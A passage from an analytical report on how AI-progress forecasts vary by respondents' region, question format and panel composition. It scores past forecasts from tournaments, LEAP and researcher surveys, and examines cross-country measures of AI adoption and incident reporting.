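Translation is an unlikely cause, since the published questionnaires are in English and the respondents publish research in English. Some people may still have misread a question in their second language. In the 2023 survey, 206 people gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time, such as a lower chance that AI would reach a milestone by 2043 than by 2033. Grace and colleagues removed these answers, but less obvious misunderstandings would have remained.

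A single ambiguous phrase in the definition of HLMI probably doesn't explain the 2016 gap, because the question about automating all jobs produced a similar gap. People educated in Asia could still have read words such as "feasible" differently in both questions. An organiser could check this by asking panel members to explain in their own words what would have to happen for a question to resolve "yes".

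### Question format

The format of a question can change forecasts as much as a respondent's region does. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for the matching years forecast a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) within 17 years. Those who were given years and asked for the matching probabilities forecast a 50% chance within 34 years. The researchers assigned the formats at random, so the difference comes from the question format rather than the respondents.

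How the milestone was described mattered even more. In the 2016 survey, respondents as a group forecast HLMI in 45 years but the automation of all jobs in 122, although a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every job. In 2023, the forecasts were 24 and 93 years.

Random assignment also means that question format can't easily explain the regional gap, since each region should have received a similar mix of formats. The 2016 regression, which included both region and format, implies that forecasts differed by a factor of about 2.9 between Asia and North America and about 1.4 between formats. Format could still contribute to the gap if people from one region reacted to it more strongly, but the regression did not test this.

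The question format may have made the gap look larger, however. People who gave probabilities for set years answered only for dates up to 40 years ahead, so any later 50% date came from extending a curve fitted to their answers. If someone gives HLMI a 7% chance within 10 years, 13% within 20 and 25% within 40, a curve with a constant yearly chance reaches 50% after about 96 years. If the answers are two to five percentage points higher, at 9%, 16% and 30%, the curve reaches 50% after about 78 years, which is 18 years sooner.

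On the same kind of curve, a 50% chance of HLMI within 30 years corresponds to a 60% chance within 40 years, and a 50% chance within 74 years corresponds to a 31% chance within 40 years. This difference of 29 percentage points is still substantial, but it sounds less extreme than a gap of 44 years. A panel could avoid much of this problem by comparing regions' probabilities for dates that members actually considered.

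None of these explanations accounts for the whole gap, so an organiser can't tell whether people educated in Asia would bring new evidence, a different bias or a different way of answering. Scored forecasts on questions that resolve sooner could help to distinguish between these possibilities, if the organiser records where each panel member studied and works.

### Regions that the surveys barely cover

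The surveys contain too few people from Africa and Latin America to show how their forecasts differ. In 2023, only 72 of the 1,609 HLMI forecasters in the regional comparison had studied outside Asia, Europe and North America. The "other regions" category therefore combines people who may have little in common.

Most of the Asian group in the 2019 survey also came from two educational systems. Of the 94 forecasters educated in Asia, 41 had studied in China and 25 in India. Zhang and colleagues plot separate forecasts for the two countries, but groups this small give only rough estimates, and the survey provides little evidence about researchers from Indonesia or Vietnam.

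All four surveys recruited people through international machine-learning conferences or journals. A hospital manager in Lagos or an industrial engineer in São Paulo would not have been invited, though either might know more than a conference author about how AI spreads locally. No recent survey appears to have asked the same date-specific questions of large groups of experts living in China, India, Africa and Latin America.

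### Who sits on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP recruits more widely by profession. Of the 339 experts in its first three rounds, 76 were computer scientists, 76 worked in the AI industry, 68 were economists and 119 worked on AI policy. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the four groups' forecasts.

How members were recruited helps explain why so many live in North America. The organisers approached researchers who were highly cited or had top-rated conference papers, staff at leading AI companies, members of a panel of US economists and researchers at policy institutes. Brookings, RAND and several other US institutes are among the best represented. North America accounted for 60% of the experts in the target group, only slightly less than its 67% share of first-round respondents.

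The organisers corrected for such differences by reweighting, a common method in opinion polls that counts respondents from underrepresented groups more and those from overrepresented groups less. The weights covered continent, age, gender, education, experience, profession, employment at a top AI company and ties to effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good. After reweighting, North Americans made up 62% of the panel, and the aggregate results hardly changed.

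The adjustment was so small that even a large regional disagreement would barely change the panel's mean, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of geography on forecasts. If the panel had been reweighted only by continent, each person outside North America would have counted about 24% more than each person in it. Suppose North American members forecast that AI will assist with 20% of work hours and the others forecast 30%. Reweighting would raise the panel's mean from 23.3% to 23.8%.

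The mean would also change little with the much larger gap from the 2016 survey. If every North American panelist said 74 years and everyone else said 30, reducing the North American share from 67% to 62% would lower the mean from 59.5 to 57.3 years. A panel that was one-third North American would have a mean of about 45 years. The change from 67% to 62% would also have little effect on the median, which LEAP reports, unless the forecasts near it are far apart.

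An improvement in accuracy would be equally hard to detect. In the earlier example, where errors correlated at 0.5 within a region and 0.2 between regions, a very large panel from one region would have an expected squared error of 50. Splitting the panel 67% to 33% between two regions lowers this to 36.7, and reweighting it to 62% and 38% lowers it to 35.9, a further reduction of only about 2%.

The organisers also adjusted several characteristics at once, so some effects could have cancelled others. The share of experts with ties to effective altruism fell from 28% to 12%, a much bigger change than the geographic one. As with contribution weighting, reweighting can't show what people who never joined would have said.

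LEAP's figures also record where panel members live, while the gap in the researcher surveys depends on where respondents studied. A panel with 67% of its members in North America could include many people educated in China or India, or almost none. The organisers would need to know both where each member lives and where they studied to test regional mixing by regrouping members into single-region and mixed crowds.

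Many of LEAP's questions are also about the United States, including the share of American electricity that AI will use and the share of ride-hailing trips that autonomous vehicles will provide. Experts elsewhere may have less local knowledge of these topics. Questions about AI use in several countries would be a fairer test, because members from each region might know something the others don't.

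## How forecasts of AI progress have turned out

Researchers educated in Asia and those educated in North America disagree by years about when AI will match humans at everything, and nobody can score those forecasts yet. But some forecasts about nearer events, such as how well AI systems would do on a particular test by 2025, can now be scored. The results help show whether groups that disagree tend to err in opposite directions, in which case mixing them helps a lot, or in the same direction by different amounts.

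### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). The participants worked through four stages and earned rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. Of the 172 questions, 38 had resolved by mid-2025.

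The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI outcomes that later occurred. Three are scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (exam questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students.

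| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 15.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 16.1% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 31.8% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 17.2% |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated AI progress every time. If the benchmark figures are the probabilities they gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, well-calibrated forecasters would average about 50% over many benchmarks. On these three, the superforecasters averaged 12% and the experts 30%.

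The groups disagreed substantially, but only about how slow progress would be. If we treat the four outcomes as yes-or-no events, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58. An equal mix of their forecasts scores 0.69, less than 0.01 better than the average of the two scores and clearly worse than the experts' score.

Superforecasters were more accurate than experts about climate technology. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, and the experts' forecast was again further off. Specialists in both fields expected faster progress in their own technology than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate only for AI.

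Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Combining forecasts improved accuracy much more than choosing between the groups would have. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, while the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. Taking the median canceled out many individual mistakes but not the groups' shared underestimate of AI progress. Even the median did not clearly beat a simple formula that extended recent trends.

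The participants had also spent months reading one another's arguments, so their forecasts were not independent. The published results compare superforecasters, experts and members of the public, but do not show whether participants from different countries made different errors.

### Averaging two low probabilities

The Olympiad question shows why a large disagreement can be almost worthless to a panel. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had given this nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters had, but both probabilities were low:

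Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955

Experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835

Equal mix: (0.0545 − 1)² = 0.894

The two groups' scores average 0.895, so mixing them improves on that average by only 0.001. This improvement is the variance term in the diversity prediction theorem. Each group's forecast is 3.15 percentage points from the mean of the two forecasts, and 0.0315² is about 0.001.

Extremizing would have made the combined forecast worse. Squaring the odds, which was right for the two people who saw separate coin flips, lowers the forecast from 5.45% to 0.3% and raises the Brier score to 0.993. The correction assumes that the two low forecasts come from separate evidence against an event, but here both groups may have made the same mistake.

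If the organisers had found a third group that gave the event a 90% chance, the mean of the three groups would have been 34%, with a Brier score of 0.44, about half that of the original mix. But the median would have been 8.6%, the experts' forecast. Organisers who recruit people for their different views can therefore lose most of what those people add by reporting the median.

Nobody knows whether such a group existed in 2022, or where its members would have lived. Its members would also have needed to be right for reasons that applied to other questions. For example, people who expected every technology to arrive quickly would have improved the forecasts about the Olympiad but worsened those about hydrogen.

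### One community's forecasts for 2025

A fairly uniform group can also forecast well. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a website about AI trends, asked its readers and followers to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later analysed the 421 responses.

Most respondents came through the site's newsletter and posts on X. Nearly three-quarters said they had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, while the corresponding forecast in the largest survey of AI researchers was 2047. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes. Epoch AI describes these views as fairly common among people who work on AI safety.

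Their median forecasts for five benchmarks were mostly close:

| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

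The group's forecasts were too high for software and 20 points too low for cybersecurity. Some respondents had expected companies to avoid reporting high cybersecurity scores, because these would be a sign that their models could help attackers.

This doesn't show that a uniform community forecasts AI better than the tournament's mixed participants, because the two groups weren't given the same questions at the same time. The tournament's participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out. The AI Digest's respondents looked only a year ahead, and many had seen the results of OpenAI's o3 model, which had just raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%.

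The community was less accurate about revenue. It forecast that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together have annualised revenue (their current rate of sales, expressed per year) of $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given a partly outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, and many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple. Even tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

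It also predicted that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. People who think about AI all day may overestimate how much others think about it. A pollster might have corrected this, and someone who sells software to large companies might have known more about revenue. These two people could bring different information to a panel even if they both lived in San Francisco.

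Members of this community gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, but OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI points to another study in which superforecasters and biology experts also greatly underestimated how much language models would help people with biological work.

In the survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 generally gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later. The two groups were about equally accurate, and the slight advantage of those with later dates could easily be chance. The regional gap in long-term forecasts is therefore a poor guide to which region's researchers would do better on questions that resolve within a year.

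### Disagreement within LEAP

LEAP's members also disagree widely, but not by profession. Murphy and colleagues compared four groups (computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts), two at a time, on every forecast where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and about 20 would be expected to by chance. The groups are small, so the researchers could have missed modest differences.

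Disagreement between individual experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other 49%. Replacing an economist with a computer scientist would therefore change the panel's forecasts much less than replacing one economist with another who disagrees.

In the first three rounds, superforecasters predicted significantly slower progress than experts in 26% of cases and faster progress in 4%. In one exception, superforecasters expected drugs discovered with AI to account for 45% of US sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

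By the spring of 2026, superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than experts on several important questions. In the eighth round, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June, both groups gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The survey defined this as a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. If this happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. The experts' uncertainty is much larger than this gap, as they put the date at 2039 or earlier with 25% probability and later than 2065 with 25% probability.

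Both groups had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society since the summer of 2025. On a scale where credit cards rate 7 and electricity rates 8, the experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between the groups.

This makes it risky to correct for a group's past bias. After the 2022 tournament, an organiser might reasonably have given experts more weight so that a panel would predict faster AI progress. On some questions in 2026, the same weighting would have made the panel predict slower progress.

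### Forecasts that progress overtook

LEAP's early results suggest that its members still underestimate how fast AI improves on tests. In late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within a few weeks of the survey closing. A reader commented on the post that the model had solved five of 15 problems, so one or two lucky answers could have changed the score considerably.

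In April and May 2026, members forecast the longest "time horizon" that any model would reach by the end of the year. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, defines this as the length of software task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how many hours the task takes a human expert. The record was then 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

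A record can only rise, so the public's forecast was already too low with more than seven months of the year left. If the record rose by another half hour, all three groups' forecasts were too low, and no average of them could have been right.

Superforecasters also expected AI to overtake them sooner than any other group did. In a survey round published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy, by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the summary containing this figure gives a very different impression from the full results. By July, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best AI systems were probably about as accurate as the superforecasters' median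 but had not clearly surpassed it.

### The Millennium Prize forecast

The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000, with a prize of $1 million for each. Mathematicians had solved only one by August 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), LEAP asked experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025 how likely AI was to solve another, or substantially help to solve it. The median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. For 2040, a quarter of experts said 30% or less and a quarter said 81% or more.

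On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the agents found the proof in 88 hours and that another AI model then put it into a form a computer could check. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of a second Millennium problem, the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's Claude model. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians verified the proof's 17 million lines of computer code the next day.

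If the question is counted as a "yes", the median forecast for 2040 has a Brier score of 0.16 and the median for 2030 has a score of 0.64. An expert who gave the lower-quartile answer for 2030, 10%, would score 0.81, and one who gave the upper-quartile answer, 50%, would score 0.25.

One such event doesn't prove bad calibration. The Olympiad, programming and time-horizon results point in the same direction, but they aren't fully independent tests, because faster progress in AI reasoning could have caused all of them. Ten missed benchmark forecasts may therefore provide little more evidence about a panel than two or three would.

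The experts' written reasons suggest that particular information affected their forecasts. Those who gave high probabilities most often mentioned a January 2025 claim by the head of Google DeepMind that the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes. Those who gave low probabilities generally didn't mention it, although a few dismissed it as corporate talk. One of them instead cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who had said in June that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

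People who followed the relevant area of mathematics had access to better information. According to Quanta Magazine, OpenAI's proof relied heavily on a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid whose methods differed radically from those of most others in the field. By 2023, they had used it to show that a related set of equations could break down under an irregular outside force. A forecaster who knew this work might have seen that Navier–Stokes was closer to a solution than its reputation suggested. That forecaster could well have been in Madrid, but a panel would not have found them by recruiting on nationality.

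### Scoring the researcher surveys by region

Nobody appears to have published scores for the AI researcher surveys by region. The closest work, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023), scored the median forecasts of all respondents together. Levermore judged which of 32 narrow tasks, such as writing a hit song, AI could do within about five and a half years of the survey. The forecasts implied that about nine would be feasible by then, and Levermore counted ten.

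The median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19, which Levermore changed to 0.21 in an update to the post after reconsidering two tasks. This is only a modest success, because someone who knew that ten of the 32 tasks would become feasible, but not which ones, could have scored 0.21 by giving each a 31% probability. The judgments were partly subjective, and Levermore rounded most probabilities down, which probably made the experts look less accurate than they were.

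Levermore also calculated that multiplying or dividing the experts' expected waiting times for all tasks by 1.5 would have worsened their score to 0.26 or 0.27. A region whose researchers expected every task that much sooner would therefore have done worse over this period, although forecasts from 2022 onwards were mostly too slow. Including those researchers could have made a panel less accurate in the earlier period and more accurate in the later one.

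Public survey data might allow a proper comparison of forecasts by region. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) says its questions are nearly identical to those in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, so a researcher could score forecasts for the same tasks across all three. The 2019 survey might also help, because Zhang and colleagues tried to write milestones that could plausibly resolve in the real world. They also warn that leading experts don't necessarily make the best forecasts.

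A researcher would first choose a cutoff date, such as the end of 2026, and have judges who hadn't seen the forecasts decide which tasks AI could do by then. The researcher would then turn each person's answers into a probability for that date and compare the average Brier scores of people educated in Asia, Europe and North America. The comparison would need to include tasks that AI still couldn't do, because scoring only completed tasks would limit the sample to those that AI could do early and make every region look too pessimistic.

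To test whether mixing regions helps, which regional averages would not show, the researcher could regroup respondents into single-region and mixed crowds, as in the experiments on social groups, and check whether the mixed crowds beat even the more accurate region. Forecast years would be especially useful because some can be too early and others too late, so their errors partly cancel when averaged, whereas probabilities for a yes-or-no outcome all err in the same direction. If only a few people from each region answered a given question, the researcher would have to combine many tasks, and the result might still be uncertain.

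The Asian-educated group's 2016 forecast that retail sales could be automated in ten years came due in 2026. To score it, judges would have to decide whether a machine could now do a shop assistant's whole job better and more cheaply than a person, even if no shop has tried using one.

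## Forecasting AI adoption and incidents across countries

If adding members from more countries improves a panel's forecasts on any subject, it should improve forecasts of AI adoption and incidents, because both depend on local conditions. An AI system's score on a programming benchmark is the same in Seoul and Lagos, but the number of people who use it in each city depends on its price, their internet connections, how well it handles Korean or Yoruba, and what the law allows. The harm it does depends on these factors too, and the harm on record also depends on whether anyone reports it.

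### How much AI use varies

Microsoft publishes one of the broadest comparisons, which covers 147 economies according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period:

| | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
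| Singapore | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| France | 44.0% | 47.8% | 49.6% |
| South Korea | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33% |
| World | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

The first two columns come from Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the third comes from an article in the newspaper Al Bayan, *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026) ("The UAE leads the world in generative AI use at 73.3%"). Americans are half as likely as Singaporeans to use AI, although American companies make many of the leading products. In some of the least developed countries in Asia and sub-Saharan Africa, fewer than 10% of working-age people used AI in 2025, according to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*.

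A forecaster can predict much of this variation from countries' income and internet access, without visiting them. Anthropic (2026) found that income per head explains differences in the use of its Claude models well. In early 2026, 27.5% of working-age people in the Global North (broadly, the richer countries) used AI, compared with 15.4% in the Global South. But about 90% of people in the North are online, compared with only 66% in the South, so among people with internet access the figures would be roughly 31% and 23%.

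Language explains some of the differences in AI adoption between countries. Microsoft found that countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little text for training models, use AI less than their income and internet access would predict. A Lao speaker who has tried the latest models could tell a forecasting panel whether the gap in Laos is about to narrow.

### Where the figures disagree

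Anthropic measures something different, the use of its own product relative to population:

Usage index = country's share of Claude use / country's share of the world's working-age population

In September 2025, Anthropic put the index at 4.6 for Singapore, 2.9 for Canada, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. By this measure, Singaporeans used Claude 23 times as much per person as Nigerians did. India still accounted for 5.8% of all Claude use that November, second only to the United States, according to Anthropic.

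The two companies' rankings also conflict. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Australia now leads the world in Claude use per person, with more than six times the use expected for its population. Australia ranks eleventh in Microsoft's latest figures, at 40.7%. Both rankings can be right, because a programmer who runs Claude all day adds a lot to Anthropic's index but counts as one person in Microsoft's estimate, the same as someone who opened a chatbot once. A panel forecasting which country will have the highest AI use would first have to specify which ranking it means.

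Official surveys could settle some of this if statistics offices all asked the same question about the same period, but they generally don't. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, used commercial web-traffic data for its comparison, *How people are using GenAI chatbots*.

Microsoft estimates AI adoption from activity on its own platforms, adjusted for each country's population, internet access and mix of devices. Where it has too little data, it gives a country the average for its region, as Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) points out. Several countries in sub-Saharan Africa therefore have identical figures. Someone who knows one of those countries well has no advantage in forecasting its published figure, because the figure contains no information about the country. Our World in Data's *Estimated share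 of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) adds that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China, and that the estimates leave out AI features inside other software.

Methods also change between editions. Anthropic's earlier reports each used a seven-day sample of conversations, but its June 2026 report used continuous sampling (Anthropic, 2026). Part of any apparent trend from the earlier reports to this one could come from the change in method.

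### A question about South Korea

Suppose ten panelists, one of whom lives in Seoul, forecast the share of working-age South Koreans that Microsoft will report as AI users for the second quarter of 2027.

The published figures already narrow the range of plausible forecasts. South Korea's share rose by 3.5 percentage points in the latest quarter, and four more quarters at that rate would take it from 40.6% to about 55%. But growth may slow as use spreads. In the same quarter, the shares in Norway, Ireland and France, which are all close to 50%, rose by only 0.8 to 1.8 points. At those rates, South Korea would reach 44% to 48% after four quarters. A careful forecaster in any country could use these figures to arrive at 49%.

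The member in Seoul may know something that isn't in these figures. Suppose a mobile operator there plans to include an AI subscription in phone contracts that cover 20% of working-age people. About half of those people would be using AI by 2027 anyway. If three in ten of the others try the service, the national share rises by 3 points, to 52%.

Even if that is right, the panel's forecast barely changes. With nine members at 49% and one at 52%, the mean is 49.3% and the median is still 49%. The local member has much more influence if the others can read the reason for the higher forecast. A member in Toronto could then use a translation tool to check the operator's announcement, which they had no reason to look for before.

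The reason could also mislead the panel, because Microsoft may not count people who use the assistant if the operator builds it into its own app. The published share would then stay at 49%, and a panel that had followed its local member would have forecast 3 points too high. Anyone who had read Microsoft's technical paper could have warned the panel, regardless of where they lived.

South Korea's experience suggests that knowing a country's language can matter more to a forecaster than living there. According to Microsoft, AI use in South Korea rose by about five percentage points in the second half of 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean than earlier models. A Korean speaker in Seoul or Los Angeles could have noticed the improvement within days, while other forecasters could read about its effect only months later. The timing doesn't prove that better Korean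 caused the increase, but the improvement would have been a useful clue that use might rise.

There is no known scored comparison of local and outside forecasters on AI adoption or incidents. In finance, analysts who work near a company's operations tend to forecast its profits more accurately, but profits are a different kind of question. Microsoft's quarterly figures would allow a direct test. An organiser could ask panel members in ten countries to forecast the next figure for all ten, then compare each country's local and outside forecasts with a simple continuation of the trend. Countries whose figures are regional averages would have to be excluded. Over a single quarter, the trend might be too accurate for anyone to improve on much, so forecasts a year ahead would be more informative.

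### What LEAP asks about adoption

LEAP's adoption questions offer less scope for such a test, because many of them concern the United States. These are some of the experts' median forecasts from the first three rounds, as Murphy and colleagues report them:

| Question | Starting figure | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| US work hours that generative AI assists | 4.1% | 18% |
| US electricity that AI uses | 1% | 7% |
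| US ride-hailing trips in autonomous vehicles | not given | 20% |
| Adults who use AI for companionship every day | 6% | 15% |
| Global private investment in AI | $130 billion | $260 billion |

The experts also expected AI to use 12% of US electricity by 2040, and 30% of adults to use AI for companionship daily. The public expected slower adoption at work, with a median forecast that 10% of work hours would involve AI by 2030.

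Even in the United States, the current level of AI use is uncertain. When LEAP's members forecast the share of work hours assisted by AI, the organisers showed them a starting figure of 2%, from an early version of a study. The study's revised estimate is 1.6% to 6.6%, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The median forecast of 18% was nine times the figure members saw, but only about four times the revised midpoint. If members reasoned mainly about growth, a better starting figure could have doubled their forecasts. The AI Digest's respondents, who also saw an outdated figure, underestimated AI companies' revenue. Recruiting from more countries would correct such an error only if a new recruit questioned the starting figure.

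### Harm events, cybercrime and government restrictions

LEAP's ninth round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and dealt mainly with harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) compares the answers of experts, superforecasters and the public, but does not compare members' answers across countries.

One question was whether AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, comes by 2035. Together, the experts' two answers imply a roughly 31% chance of such an event by 2035.

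Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Fifty deaths would make the news almost anywhere, but AI's role in them might go unreported. If a power cut shuts down hospitals, for example, someone has to trace the fault to an AI system and publish the finding. This is more likely in a country with independent accident investigators, so a forecaster needs some idea of where the event will happen as well as how likely it is.

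The cybercrime question has a narrower source, the losses that people report to the FBI. These came to nearly $21 billion in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. The experts' median forecasts depended on how fast AI progresses by 2030:

| Year | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

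These totals exclude fraud that a victim in Jakarta reports only to the Indonesian police. They could also rise without any increase in crime if more American victims complained. An Indonesian fraud investigator might still help the panel by recognising a new kind of scam before it reached the United States.

Both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A ban in India or China would not count. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. That order did not count either, because Anthropic had already released both models.

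LEAP's members also forecast whether more of the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian. The Economist Intelligence Unit, a research company, currently classes two of the ten, China and Russia, as authoritarian. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert gives about a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will be classed as authoritarian too by 2040. A panel drawn mostly from North America may know little about politics in some of those eight, such as India, Japan and Italy.

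### How incidents reach a database

Most counts of AI incidents are based on news reports. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm such as fatal accidents and wrongful arrests, and the OECD runs a similar monitor. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that the true number of incidents is probably higher than the database's count, because the database relies on public media reports.

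The language of a report affects whether it enters a dataset. The AI Incident Database at first accepted reports only in English, and later began to index other languages with the help of machine translation. Event Registry, a news-monitoring service, processes more than 150,000 English-language articles a day, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares coverage of AI risks in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa, but includes only articles published in English, so it would miss a wrongful arrest that only Hindi newspapers covered.

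Iradukunda (2026), in *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety*, reports that African countries accounted for about 1.3% of the incidents in the OECD's monitor and 4.2% of those in the AI Incident Database between February 2020 and July 2026. Africa has about 18% of the world's people. Lower use of AI explains part of the gap, but if Africans used AI at half the world's average rate, they would still make up about 9% of users. The two sources' figures for Africa also differ by a factor of about three.

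Many AI harms in Africa never become public, which Iradukunda considers a larger problem than the databases' coverage. The AI Incident Database already scans African news and fact-checking services. Most of the recorded African cases are deepfakes, scams and other harms that are easy to discover, while a faulty system inside a government office may go unnoticed for years.

Press attention also shifts between subjects. An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, tracks changes in the share of coverage given to themes such as child safety, privacy and cyberattacks. A theme's share can fall while the number of incidents rises because journalists have turned to newer subjects.

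### Forecasting the reporting as well as the event

Someone who forecasts a database's count for one country is really forecasting three things:

Expected count = incidents × share that the press covers × share of those that the database includes

Suppose a country has 200 incidents this year, its press covers 10% of them, and the database includes half of those, for a count of 10. Next year, incidents rise by a fifth to 240, and the press still covers 10%, but the database's staff add the country's main language and include 90% of the covered incidents. The count rises to about 22. A forecaster who predicted the increase in incidents exactly, but assumed that the database would still include half of those covered, would have forecast a count of 12.

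Averaging doesn't help if every member makes that assumption. The organiser also has to set a date for taking the count, because the database's staff keep adding incidents from past years. The count for 2027 may be much lower in January 2028 than in 2030.

The people who know most about each part of the calculation may live far apart. A journalist in Nairobi might know that two Kenyan newspapers have just hired technology reporters, which would raise the share of incidents that the press covers. The database's editors would know whether it will soon accept reports in Swahili.

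## Panels of language models and shared error

Researchers can't change where a human forecaster grew up, but they can run close equivalents of that experiment on language models. They can ask one model the same question ten times, replace it with another company's model, change the documents it reads, or tell it to answer as an Indonesian economist, while keeping everything else the same. The results apply to human panels only where people differ in the same way. They matter more now that models forecast about as well as skilled people.

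### Models compared with skilled forecasters

Metaculus runs tournaments in which ten professional forecasters compete with bots, which are programs that use language models to research and answer questions. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of ten top bots scored −20. It would get that score by consistently giving 49% to outcomes that the professionals gave 60%. In spring 2026, according to Metaculus, the bot team scored −1.25. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer, a gap that could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

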